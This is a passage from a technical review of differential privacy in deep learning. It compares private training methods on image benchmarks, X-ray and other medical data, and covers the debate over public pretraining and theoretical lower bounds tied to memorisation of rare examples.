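Most later work on training from scratch tries to filter noise out of the gradients after adding it. This is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget. *DiSK* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) uses the Kalman filter, a tool for tracking a moving object from unreliable measurements. The true gradient usually changes little between steps, so the method predicts it from earlier steps and corrects the prediction with each new noisy gradient. Shanmugam and colleagues instead rely on a network's gradient tending to lie in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all directions. Their method keeps the directions of the noisy gradient and evens out their sizes, which helps when the batch is large enough for the true gradient's directions to stand out from the noise. With small batches, it amplifies the noise and makes the model worse.

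The table compares results without pretraining on real photographs.

| Source | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | ImageNet, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 56.8 | 81.4 | 32.4 |
| Sander and colleagues, 2022 | – | – | 39.2 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2023 (artificial images) | 72.3 | 85.3 | 39.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | – | 75 | 36.9 |

The newer methods improve greatly on their own baselines, but those baselines are often well below the record. Zhang and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 63% to 75%, which is six points below the 2022 result at the same ε. Shanmugam and colleagues report a gain of 20.9% over DP-SGD for one network, but their best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 4 is 50.3%, compared with the 73.5% that De and colleagues reached at the same ε four years earlier. On ImageNet, the record has hardly changed since 2022. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), which adapts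 the step size for each weight while using little memory, scored slightly below the 39.2% of Sander and colleagues.

With pretraining on real images, private classifiers have little accuracy left to gain on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues used CLIP, a public model trained on images and captions from the internet, to turn each picture into a list of 768 numbers. They grouped the lists for each class into clusters, estimated the centre and spread of each cluster with DP noise, and trained a small ordinary network on artificial lists drawn from those estimates. The network reached 97.0% accuracy at ε = 8 and lost only 0.4 points when they tightened the privacy budget to ε = 1. The developer can train any number of models on the artificial lists without using more of the budget.

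Panda and colleagues reached 99.0% at ε = 1 with a network pretrained on ImageNet, half a point below the best unprotected result. Tang and colleagues had already listed that result when Zhou and colleagues presented the 97.0% as a new record. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, where *DP-MicroAdam* reached 83.6% at ε = 8 after pretraining on ImageNet, about 12 points below the best unprotected result.

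### Protecting the images but not the labels

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with a new method for training from scratch, against 92.35% for the same network without privacy. This is 26 points above the 2022 result at the same privacy budget, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only the training images and treats the labels as public.

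At each step, the network assigns every image in the batch a probability for each class. The method replaces these with random probabilities drawn from a distribution weighted towards the originals. It then compares the random probabilities with the true label and updates the weights as usual, without clipping. With ten classes, it randomises only ten numbers per image, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to millions of weights. It also trains about twice as fast as DP-SGD.

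How much protection is lost under the weaker guarantee depends on what the labels are. In the hospital example, the label is whether a past patient developed the disease, which may be the most sensitive fact in the record. Rao and colleagues argue that diagnoses may already be accessible through public health registries, but registries normally publish totals, not the diagnosis of each named patient. The method is better suited to labels that people have published themselves, such as public film ratings used alongside private facts about the raters. Rao and colleagues state that DP-SGD's protection is strictly stronger, so their method's 83% accuracy and DP-SGD's 57% do not reflect the same level of privacy.

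The privacy proof also appears to have a gap. It treats the weight update as post-processing of the randomised probabilities, which would use no extra privacy budget. But post-processing must not use the private records again, and the update does. In the simplest case, a single-layer network, each weight changes by an error signal multiplied by the brightness of one pixel in the training image. The method randomises the error signal but not the pixel, and without clipping there is no fixed limit on how much one image can change the weights. Unless someone closes this gap, the result does not show what accuracy is possible at ε = 1, even for the images alone.

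Mistakes of this kind are common. Mokhtari and colleagues write that it is "notoriously easy to have bugs in a proof of DP", and their public leaderboard for private image classifiers marks every new entry as unverified until somebody has reproduced the result and checked the proof.

### The dispute over public pretraining

The best results all depend on pretraining with large image collections that are treated as public. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to this in a 2022 position paper, first because data on the open web may still raise privacy concerns. People post things for a particular audience, and others post things about them without asking. A model can memorise such data during pretraining, and applying DP during fine-tuning does not protect it. Calling the finished model "private" may therefore mislead the people whose data was used in pretraining. De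 and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their paper.

Second, the benchmarks favor the method. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of photographs of everyday things, as do the collections used for pretraining, so the model has little left to learn in the private stage. A hospital's images may have few counterparts on the web, so the same approach may help it much less.

The ImageNet results support this second point. At ε = 8, De and colleagues got 32.4% accuracy with no pretraining and 81.3% with a network pretrained on JFT-300M. An earlier team got 47.8% at ε = 10 after pretraining on Places-365, a far smaller dataset of scenes rather than objects. The networks differed too, but the choice of public data clearly matters a lot. The largest version of OpenCLIP, a public model trained on about two billion captioned web images, classifies about 80% of ImageNet's test images correctly when given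 only the names of the classes. It never trained on ImageNet, the private dataset in these experiments, so its ε is 0, yet it is twice as accurate as the best model trained from scratch at ε = 8.

The third objection is that pretraining helps the largest models most, and ordinary users can't run those on their own devices. They would have to send their data to a company that can. A model that protects its training data well could still leave people worse off, because using it would expose more of their input data.

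Supporters of public pretraining can answer some of these objections. The guarantee for the private records holds for any pretraining data that doesn't include those records. For this reason, De and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates of ImageNet's images from both Google collections. In an early version they had checked only against the test images, and several results improved after they fixed the mistake. A developer can also pretrain on data that raises no privacy concern, such as licensed images or the artificial textures of Tang and colleagues, although the textures help much less than photographs do.

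Tang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that public data can be very useful even when it is unlike the private data. In practice, Zhou and colleagues' CLIP-based classifier reached 93.1% accuracy at ε = 10 on microscope images of lymph-node tissue, within 2.6 points of the best unprotected result. This is evidence that pretraining can help with more than everyday photographs, though one success does not show how well the approach works in medicine generally.

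Mokhtari and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Kamath, would still allow public data, but want researchers to report results separately for no public data, for ImageNet, for one large web collection and for "anything goes". They also want the leaderboard to show how well a pretrained model performs before it sees any private data, since researchers could otherwise announce a record for private training that such a model already beats. On this view, the 86.7% on ImageNet is a fair measure of how protecting 1.27 million images affects accuracy when four billion similar ones need no protection, but few hospitals are in that position.

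### Text and tables of personal records

Text classifiers are almost always built from a pretrained language model, so the dispute applies to them too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned such models with DP on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, and their filter raised the score from 81% to 86% with a privacy budget of ε ≤ 8.

The choice of training method can matter even more for text than for images. *DP-FedAdamW* (2026) compares several methods for federated training of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with DP. Two of the tests are SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and MNLI, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Plain averaging of the updates gave 49.1% on SST-2 and 35.5% on MNLI, about the same as guessing. A method that adapts the step size for each weight gave 91.2%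 and 78.7%. RoBERTa's developers reported about 95% and 88% in ordinary training, so the remaining gaps are roughly 4 and 9 points. As with images, the gap is larger for the harder task. Part of each gap may come from the federated set-up instead of the noise.

For tables of personal records, the usual test is Adult, a set of about 49,000 records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation and similar details. Simple models work well on data like this, and they can reach ε = 1 or below with only a slight loss of accuracy. But even a slight loss can matter here, because always predicting the lower income is right about 76% of the time, and the best models without privacy protection reach only about 87%. A loss of two points, which would be small on CIFAR-10, would be almost a fifth of that 11-point gain.

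The largest test of DP on text so far is VaultGemma, a general language model rather than a classifier, which Google released in September 2025. It has a billion weights, and Google trained all of it from scratch with DP, so the objection about public pretraining doesn't apply. Its budget is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the guarantee is weaker for a person or a fact that appears in many sequences. In Google's own comparison, VaultGemma performed about as well as unprotected models of similar size from roughly five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

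To plan the training run, Google's researchers first worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how good a model will be from its size, the amount of training and, in this case, the amount of noise. The key quantity was again the noise relative to the batch size. According to the formulas, the best model for a given amount of computing is much smaller than in ordinary training and is trained with much larger batches. They also predict that loosening the privacy budget soon stops helping unless the developer adds more data or computing too.

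## Do the benchmark results carry over to medical data?

The results on everyday photographs carry over only partly to medical data. A looser privacy budget and good initial weights also reduce the accuracy loss on medical images. But several techniques that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 do little for X-rays and eye photographs, and pretraining on ordinary photographs helps less reliably. The smallest accuracy losses come from models pretrained on other patients' medical images, and those patients' privacy may need protection too.

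### X-rays and eye photographs

Mokhtari and colleagues designed their benchmarks to test whether progress on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet helps with data that a hospital would want to protect. They chose CheXpert and EyePACS partly for their size, since most public collections of retinal photographs have fewer than 100 images. On CheXpert, the classifier looks for five conditions, and one X-ray can show several of them. EyePACS gives the classifier only 35,126 photographs to learn from.

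The table gives AUROC for three kinds of model. The first passes each image through fixed, hand-designed filters that detect edges and textures, so only a small network on top learns from data. The second is a Wide-ResNet, the kind of network De and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 results. Its training starts from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet. The third is the large OpenCLIP model, kept frozen, with a small trainable network on top.

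| Dataset | Model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | Fixed filters, no pretraining | 63.7 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, no pretraining | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS | Wide-ResNet, ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| EyePACS | OpenCLIP, frozen | 65.5 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| CheXpert | Fixed filters, no pretraining | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
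| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, no pretraining | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CheXpert | Wide-ResNet, ImageNet | 78.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| CheXpert | OpenCLIP, frozen | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |

At ε = 1, the pretrained Wide-ResNet's AUROC on EyePACS is 14.3 points lower than that of the same network without DP, and 25.8 points lower than that of the best unprotected model, which reaches 95.1%. On CheXpert, the two gaps are 9.2 and 15.2 points. Tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowers AUROC by about 11 points on EyePACS and 4 on CheXpert, whichever baseline we use.

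The larger EyePACS gap probably overstates how much privacy protection lowers accuracy. The 95.1% comes from Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, who tried to reproduce a Google eye-screening system in 2019. Their model only had to detect disease serious enough to refer to a specialist, whereas the models in the table had to distinguish five grades. The Wide-ResNet was also pretrained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which put it at a disadvantage unrelated to DP.

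Mokhtari and colleagues list better private results on CheXpert from Leonard Berrada and colleagues. After pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, their model reached an AUROC of 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8. That is 7.4 and 4.5 points below the best unprotected result of 93.7%, less than half the gap for the Wide-ResNet in the table.

### What did not transfer from CIFAR-10

Mokhtari and colleagues also retested the five techniques that had improved De and colleagues' accuracy on CIFAR-10. They added the techniques in the same order, at ε = 3, and dropped any that did not help.

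Normalisation helped almost everywhere. For the fixed-filter model on EyePACS, it raised AUROC from 57.1% to 66.4%. The other four techniques together added only 0.3 points:

- Increasing the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 images helped in most of the CheXpert tests but in few of those on EyePACS.
- Weight standardisation helped on CheXpert but not on EyePACS.
- Averaging the gradients of several copies of each image mostly helped on CheXpert and mostly lowered AUROC on EyePACS.
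- Parameter averaging helped only occasionally on either dataset.

Dataset size explains part of this. Every run made 20 passes through the training images, so a batch size of 4,096 on EyePACS gives only about 170 updates. With more passes, larger batches did help the fixed-filter model.

The choice of model probably matters too. De and colleagues trained a whole network, while most of these tests trained a small network on top of fixed features. Even on CIFAR-10, the fixed-filter model gained less than one point from the four techniques after normalisation. So the techniques' failure on EyePACS does not prove that eye photographs are the cause.

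The benefit of public pretraining also varied by dataset. On CheXpert, ImageNet pretraining raised the Wide-ResNet's AUROC by only 1.6 points at ε = 1 and 3.9 points at ε = 8. On EyePACS, it added 14 points at ε = 1 and 23 at ε = 8. More public data was not always better. With only a single layer trained on top of each frozen model, OpenCLIP did better than the ImageNet network on CheXpert but worse on EyePACS, even though it was pretrained on over a thousand times as many images.

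Before any training on the medical images, OpenCLIP has an AUROC of 59.1% on CheXpert and 50.7% on EyePACS, a set of eye photographs, where it does about as well as chance. On CIFAR-10 it scores 99.75%. The paper's text gives this figure as accuracy, but it is probably AUROC, because the tables list pairs such as 99.75 (94.57) for a smaller CLIP model. The gap between the scores supports the objection that CIFAR-10 is too close to public web images to show how private training would work in a hospital.

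A developer may not need public data for some medical images. With the best combination of techniques, the fixed-filter model reached 82.2% on CheXpert at ε = 3, slightly above OpenCLIP's best score of 82.0%. Berrada and colleagues' higher scores show that pretraining can still help on X-rays, but a large public collection is not enough by itself.

### Pretraining on other patients' X-rays

If ordinary photographs are a poor preparation for X-rays, a natural alternative is to pretrain on X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, compared the two on 591,884 chest radiographs from five datasets in Vietnam, the United States, Spain and Germany. They trained the same network, with 49.5 million weights, from five starting points:

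- random weights
- ImageNet, where each picture has a label
- DINOv3, a model pretrained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled web images
- 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston
- the same X-rays, with DP during pretraining as well

The network then learned to recognise four conditions and "no finding" on each of the five datasets. The table gives the average AUROC. The losses in the last column are calculated from unrounded figures.

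| Starting point | Without DP | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 | Loss at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.1 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 | 17.8 |
| DINOv3 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 5.1 |
| Chest X-rays, with DP | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 7.3 |

Starting from a model pretrained on chest X-rays instead of ImageNet would gain a hospital only 2.6 points without DP, but 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1. Switching from ImageNet to DINOv3, which changes the pretraining method but still uses everyday images, gained 6.4 points. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had no model pretrained on unlabelled X-rays, so they could not test whether the two improvements add up.

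The X-ray model loses little because it had already been trained to recognise the same five labels before the private stage and had little left to learn. In 7 of the 100 private runs, the model performed best after its first pass through the data, and all seven had started from a model trained on chest X-rays. The loss of 5.1 points therefore applies to adapting an existing chest X-ray classifier to a new hospital under DP. A hospital that wants to detect a condition nobody has labelled before can expect to lose more.

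The larger losses in the table partly reflect how the researchers trained their network. From random weights, it reached only 64.9% on CheXpert even without DP, while Mokhtari and colleagues' Wide-ResNet reached 87.3%. The two networks detect partly different medical conditions, but a gap that wide suggests the training settings did not suit a network trained from scratch. After ImageNet pretraining, the researchers' network lost 12.5 points on CheXpert at ε ≤ 9, compared with 5 points for the Wide-ResNet at ε = 8.

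One reason is that the main experiment trained all 49.5 million weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to every one. The researchers also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. On the two datasets where they tested it, LoRA improved the private ImageNet model by 10 points on average and the private X-ray model by 2.6. With LoRA at ε ≤ 1, the X-ray model was 1.8 points below its fully trained, unprotected version on the Vietnamese dataset and 2.5 points below on CheXpert. With full private training, the gaps were 3.8 and 5.5 points. LoRA did not change the ranking of the starting points.

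In the private runs, the X-ray models also had the advantage of a learning rate (the size of each update) half that of the others. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the starting point from that of the learning rate in their comparison under DP.

The advantage of X-ray pretraining mostly held at hospitals that had contributed no training data. The researchers left out each dataset in turn, trained on the other four at ε ≤ 1, and tested on the one left out. The model pretrained on X-rays averaged 76.5%, and the one pretrained on ImageNet averaged 62.9%. The ImageNet model was slightly ahead only on the German dataset, at 67.4% against 66.2%. That dataset comes mainly from intensive care, while the pretraining X-rays came from emergency patients.

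### When the pretraining data are patients' images

Leaving the pretraining data unprotected is especially hard to defend when the data are X-rays from another hospital. MIMIC-CXR contains no names, and researchers need permission to use it. But the hospital's review board waived the requirement for individual consent, so the patients never agreed to have their X-rays treated as public.

For the fifth starting point, the researchers pretrained the network on the same X-rays with DP-SGD, at ε = 7.93 and δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶, to measure how much accuracy is lost when these patients are protected too. For the Boston patients, anything another hospital later does with that network is post-processing, so their guarantee stays the same. Fine-tuning has a separate privacy budget, which covers the second hospital's patients.

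Private pretraining lowered AUROC by about 5 points at every fine-tuning budget. At ε ≤ 1, it still gave an AUROC 4.0 points higher than DINOv3 and 10.4 points higher than ImageNet. Protecting both groups lowered AUROC by about 10 points in total, from 87.1% for the unprotected X-ray model to 77.2%.

If the second hospital trains without DP, DINOv3 is a better starting point by 1.3 points on average. The privately pretrained model is therefore useful mainly to hospitals that also train with DP. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that developers of open medical models could release versions pretrained with DP for such hospitals.

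All the privacy budgets in this study apply per radiograph, not per patient. The German dataset has 193,361 radiographs from 54,176 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. A guarantee of ε = 1 per radiograph therefore amounts to an ε of roughly 3 or 4 for an average patient, and much more for an intensive care patient X-rayed every day.

### Other kinds of medical data

Most medical research on DP uses images, so much less is known about other data. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies published up to March 2025. It concludes that models usually stay clinically useful at about ε = 10, especially for imaging, but often lose a lot of accuracy at about ε = 1. Losses tend to be larger when the dataset is small or its records vary widely.

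The table shows results from the review, one study per row, with the budget in brackets.

| Data | Measure | Without DP | Looser budget | Stricter budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 89.7 | 87.4 (ε = 7.9) | 84.0 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 99.7 | 99.3 (ε = 8) | 92.0 (ε = 0.5) |
| Brain MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1 | 90 (ε = 10) | 81.6 (ε = 1) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99.1 | 95 (ε = 7.5) | 88.3 (ε = 0.9) |
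| Magnified skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1 | 61 (ε = 10) | 43 (ε = 3) |
| Intensive-care time series | Accuracy | 88 | 78 (ε = 10) | 75 (ε = 2) |
| Tables of patient records | AUROC | 98 | 92 (ε = 10) | 70 (ε = 1) |
| DNA sequences | Accuracy | 96 | – | 87 (ε = 1) |

At the looser budgets, classifiers lose less than 3 points on the three kinds of scan, but between 4 and 10 on speech, skin photographs, time series and tables. Skin photographs are also images, so the type of data does not fully explain the difference. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the larger losses to smaller datasets, more varied inputs and harder tasks. The studies also used different networks, starting points and sometimes different ways of adding noise, so the table does not isolate the effect of the data.

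Results vary just as much within a single type of data. Accuracy fell by 10 points at ε = 5.6 in a second brain MRI study, but by only 0.6 points at ε = 1 in a study of brain waves and other sensor data. In a study of tissue slides, accuracy was 82% without DP, 81% at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10. A stricter budget should not improve accuracy, so the gap between the two DP results probably has another cause, such as chance or different training settings.

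Incomplete reporting makes such cases hard to interpret. Many of the studies reported ε but not δ, and few tested several privacy budgets. More than a third of the studies that used methods other than DP-SGD omitted the budget or how they calculated it.

Queries to a finished model trained with DP use no privacy budget, as the review explains in its section on theory. But its discussion mistakenly treats every query to a finished model as using up budget. This could mislead hospitals, because the discussion advises them to limit queries per user and cut off access when the budget runs out.

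The effect of dataset size is easier to see within a single study. The Vietnamese dataset that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used has 12,000 training images, and the other four have between 78,000 and 138,000. After ImageNet pretraining, training with DP at ε ≤ 1 instead of without DP lowered performance by 29 points on the Vietnamese dataset and by 13 to 17 on the others. After pretraining on chest X-rays, the loss on the Vietnamese dataset was less than 4 points, the smallest of the five. A small hospital can evidently avoid most of the loss by starting from a model that somebody else has trained for nearly the same task.

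Without such a model, the losses can be severe. In *Impact of differential privacy on breast ultrasound image classification performance*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had only 1,504 training images of benign and malignant tumours. They froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer, which should limit the harm from noise. With δ = 10⁻⁵, accuracy still fell from 94.9% without DP to 89.5% at ε = 10 and 77.4% at ε = 1. At ε = 0.01 it was 48.3%, below the accuracy of about 60% from always answering "benign".

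The paper recommends ε = 1 with δ = 0.1, and reports the accuracy at that setting as 87.4% in one place and 83.3% in another. In the worst case, a δ of 0.1 would completely expose about 150 of the 1,504 images, so the privacy guarantee is close to meaningless and neither figure shows a good compromise between privacy and accuracy.

Clinical text has received the least attention. The review found only one study of it and gives no accuracy figures. A newer system, *Fed-XLM-R* (2026), sorts messages about mental health by urgency and intent. Its accuracy was 92.0% without DP, 88.3% at ε = 1 and 80.6% at ε = 0.1. It starts from a pretrained language model and adds noise only to small extra components, much like the LoRA approach used on X-rays. The loss of 3.7 points at ε = 1 is in line with the best imaging results, but sorting short messages is much easier than tasks such as predicting a diagnosis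 from years of doctors' notes.

### What lost accuracy could do to patients

All these results measure how well a model ranks or labels cases, which does not tell a doctor how many patients would come to harm. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in pharmacogenetics*, tried to answer that question two years before DP-SGD took its present form. They studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too low a dose can leave a patient at risk of a stroke, and too high a dose can cause dangerous bleeding. The right dose depends partly on the patient's genes, so researchers had built models that predict it from genetic and clinical information. (These models predict a quantity instead of a category, but DP affects them in a similar way.)

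Fredrikson and colleagues showed that an attacker with a dosing model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. They then trained private versions of the model and found that DP could stop the attack if the budget was strict enough. They also simulated clinical trials in which patients received the doses the private models recommended. At the budgets that stopped the attack, the simulated patients had a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death. They concluded that the methods of the time could not both protect genetic privacy and remain safe to use.

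The attack explains part of this conflict. A good dosing model has to capture how genes affect the dose, and an attacker can use the same relationship to infer a patient's genes from the dose. That relationship is a general fact about people, which DP is not designed to hide, so a privacy budget strict enough to hide it will also make the predictions worse. A hospital that only wanted to conceal who was in the training data might be able to use a looser budget and give safer doses.

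Methods have also improved since 2014. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* (2023) proposes a new way of adding noise to simple models and tests it on warfarin records from 5,052 patients, gathered by the same international consortium. We therefore cannot infer from the 2014 risks how a dosing model built today would perform.

Few researchers have repeated this kind of simulation. *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* (2025) later trained a program to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At ε = 8, DP raised the estimated death rate by 0.6% for the least ill patients and by 4.6% for moderately ill ones, but lowered it by 4% for the most severely ill. There is no obvious reason why noise would reduce deaths among the sickest patients, so the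 estimates may be too uncertain to detect effects of this size. But the increase for moderately ill patients occurred at a privacy budget that is loose by the standards of most imaging studies.

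## Where is the trade-off steep, and how much of the loss is unavoidable?

Better methods can recover some of the accuracy lost to differential privacy, as De and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. Theorists study how far such progress can go by proving lower bounds, which are limits that no private training method can beat. The main bounds are severe when the privacy budget is strict, the dataset is small or many of the cases are rare. At ε = 8 they are much weaker and do not explain the 14 points of accuracy that the best private networks of 2022 lost on CIFAR-10 when trained from scratch.

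### Few records and many weights

For simple models, a formula shows how the loss depends on the amount of data. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied convex problems, where the error function has a single valley. They measured a model by its training loss, the number that training reduces, on a scale where one record's loss can vary by at most 1. They proved that every (ε, δ)-DP procedure with δ well below 1/*n* does badly on some dataset. For *n* records and *d* weights, its average loss there exceeds the lowest possible one by at least a constant times

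$$\min\left(1, \frac{\sqrt{d}}{n\varepsilon}\right)$$

Suppose a model has 100 weights and 10,000 training records, and ε is 1. If we ignore the constant, the extra loss is 10/10,000, or 0.001. Doubling the data to 20,000 records halves the extra loss to 0.0005, and halving ε to 0.5 brings it back to 0.001. So a hospital with twice as many records can offer a guarantee twice as strict for the same extra loss. Adding weights increases the extra loss, but less than proportionally. A model with a million weights, 10,000 times as many, has 100 times the extra loss.

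The √*d* comes from the dataset that Bassily and colleagues used in the proof. Each record is a list of *d* numbers, all either +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, and the best weights point in the direction of the records' average. Training the model therefore amounts to publishing *d* column averages. One record affects all of them, so a private procedure has to introduce error into all of them, and the errors combine to a length that grows like √*d*. The δ allowance makes the extra loss much smaller. With δ = 0, the formula has *d* in place of √*d*, and the extra loss in the example would be 0.01.

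For convex problems of this general kind, the formula can't be improved much, because Bassily and colleagues also give a noisy gradient method that matches it apart from logarithmic factors. But the extra loss may be too small to matter. Even without privacy, a model trained on *n* records can miss the best possible loss on new cases by about 1/√*n*, because its training data is a sample. The privacy term is smaller than this once *n* exceeds *d*/ε². With 100 weights, that takes about 100 records at ε = 1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.1, which helps explain why simple models can reach ε = 1 with little loss on tables such as Adult, which has about 49,000 records. With a million weights, it takes a million records at ε = 1.

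The formula can greatly overestimate the loss for a large neural network. The X-ray network of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues has 49.5 million weights, and the smallest dataset has only 12,000 training images. With these numbers, the formula gives an extra loss of 0.59 at ε = 1, more than half of the maximum. But after pretraining on other chest X-rays, the network lost less than 4 points of AUROC on that dataset.

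The theorem does not strictly apply here, since neural networks are not convex and AUROC is not training loss. The proof also relies on data whose information is spread evenly over all *d* directions, while the gradients of real networks tend to lie in a few. The bound is proportional to the size of the region where the best weights could lie, and that region is probably small for a network that has already learned to read X-rays.

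### Cases that occur only once

A large dataset can still contain too few examples of an unusual case. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this makes some memorisation necessary for good accuracy. The argument goes like this:

1. Each class is a mixture of many kinds of case. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species, from different angles, in trees or in the sky.
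2. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, which statisticians call a long tail.
3. A training set will therefore contain many kinds exactly once.
4. If the other examples do not reveal the label of such a one-off, a model can get it right only by memorising it. Having done so, it will probably also get new cases of that kind right.
5. Some one-offs are so rare that memorising them is useless, while others belong to kinds that will come up again. A single example does not show which is which, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise them all.

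In one of Feldman's calculations, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of example. The frequencies of the kinds follow Zipf's law, so the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner misclassifies about 15% of new cases, and a learner that can only guess on kinds that appeared once in training misclassifies about 22%.

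Feldman measures memorisation by how much including an example raises the probability that the model predicts its label. Differential privacy limits exactly this:

$$\Pr[\text{right with the example}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[\text{right without it}] + \delta$$

Suppose there are ten classes, and a model trained without a certain example would guess its label correctly 10% of the time. At ε = 1, if we ignore δ, a model trained with the example can be right at most 2.72 × 10%, or about 27% of the time. A model trained without differential privacy could memorise the label and always be right.

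The same inequality limits how much an example can reduce the probability of a wrong answer. A model that is wrong 90% of the time without the example must still be wrong at least 90%/*e*^ε of the time with it. The table uses the stricter limit in each case. Its last column applies to a yes-or-no diagnosis that the model could only guess without the example.

| ε | Ceiling on a one-off, starting from 10% | Ceiling on a one-off, starting from 50% |
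|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 55% |
| 1 | 27% | 82% |
| 2 | 74% | 93% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.98% |

At ε = 8, the definition of differential privacy would let a model memorise almost any one-off example, but DP-SGD allows much less memorisation. In the ε = 8 run that Gomez and colleagues analysed, an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of records outside the training set can correctly flag at most 61% of those in it. Checking whether the model labels a record correctly is one such attack, so if the model would be right 10% of the time without an example, it can be right at most 61% of the time with it. For Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the same calculation gives about 16%, well below the 27% in the table. A method that allowed as much memorisation as the definition permits could be more accurate on rare cases at the same ε and δ, but it would also be easier to attack.

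The ceiling rises quickly with the number of examples of a kind, because the guarantee for a group of records weakens as the group grows. At ε = 1, the ceiling is 27% with one example, 74% with two and 96% with three. At ε = 0.1, a kind needs ten examples to reach 27%, so a stricter budget also affects kinds that are several times more common.

Feldman also calculates how much these limits add to the overall error with ten classes, assuming that the other data doesn't help predict a one-off's label. The figures for ε = 1.8 are Feldman's, and those for ε = 1 follow from the same formula.

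| Kinds of case | Training examples | Error of the best learner | Added at ε = 1.8 | Added at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points | 5.6 points |

These are minimum losses, because they count only the kinds with a single example. Having a fifth of the data, or five times as many kinds, more than doubles the added error. If a dataset combines two groups of people, the same privacy budget lowers accuracy more for the group with less data or more varied cases. Researchers have measured such differences.

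There is good evidence that real image collections have such tails. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later identified memorised examples in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and models trained without them were clearly less accurate. Many of these examples closely resembled a test image, which the model tended to get wrong when the example was removed from training. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had also found that most images that ordinary models get right but private models misclassify are unusual.

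The weak point is the assumption that a one-off's label is hard to guess. A network that has learned from common birds what feathers and beaks look like may recognise a rare one. Outside data can help even more. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. If the network could only guess at random, the ceiling on its accuracy for a one-off at ε = 0.5 would be under 0.2%. De and colleagues reached 83.8% accuracy at ε = 0.5, less than five points below the same network without DP. Their network had already been trained on billions of other images, so it could recognise most of the test images without memorising anything from the private ones.

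Feldman also proves that a model can ignore one-off examples with almost no loss of accuracy if almost all kinds of example are either common or so rare that they are unlikely to come up again. The loss comes from kinds that turn up about once in a dataset the size of the training set.

### Storing details that have nothing to do with the task

To be accurate, a model may need to store more than the label of a one-off training example. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks in which an accurate model has to store most of the record, including details that are useless for the task.

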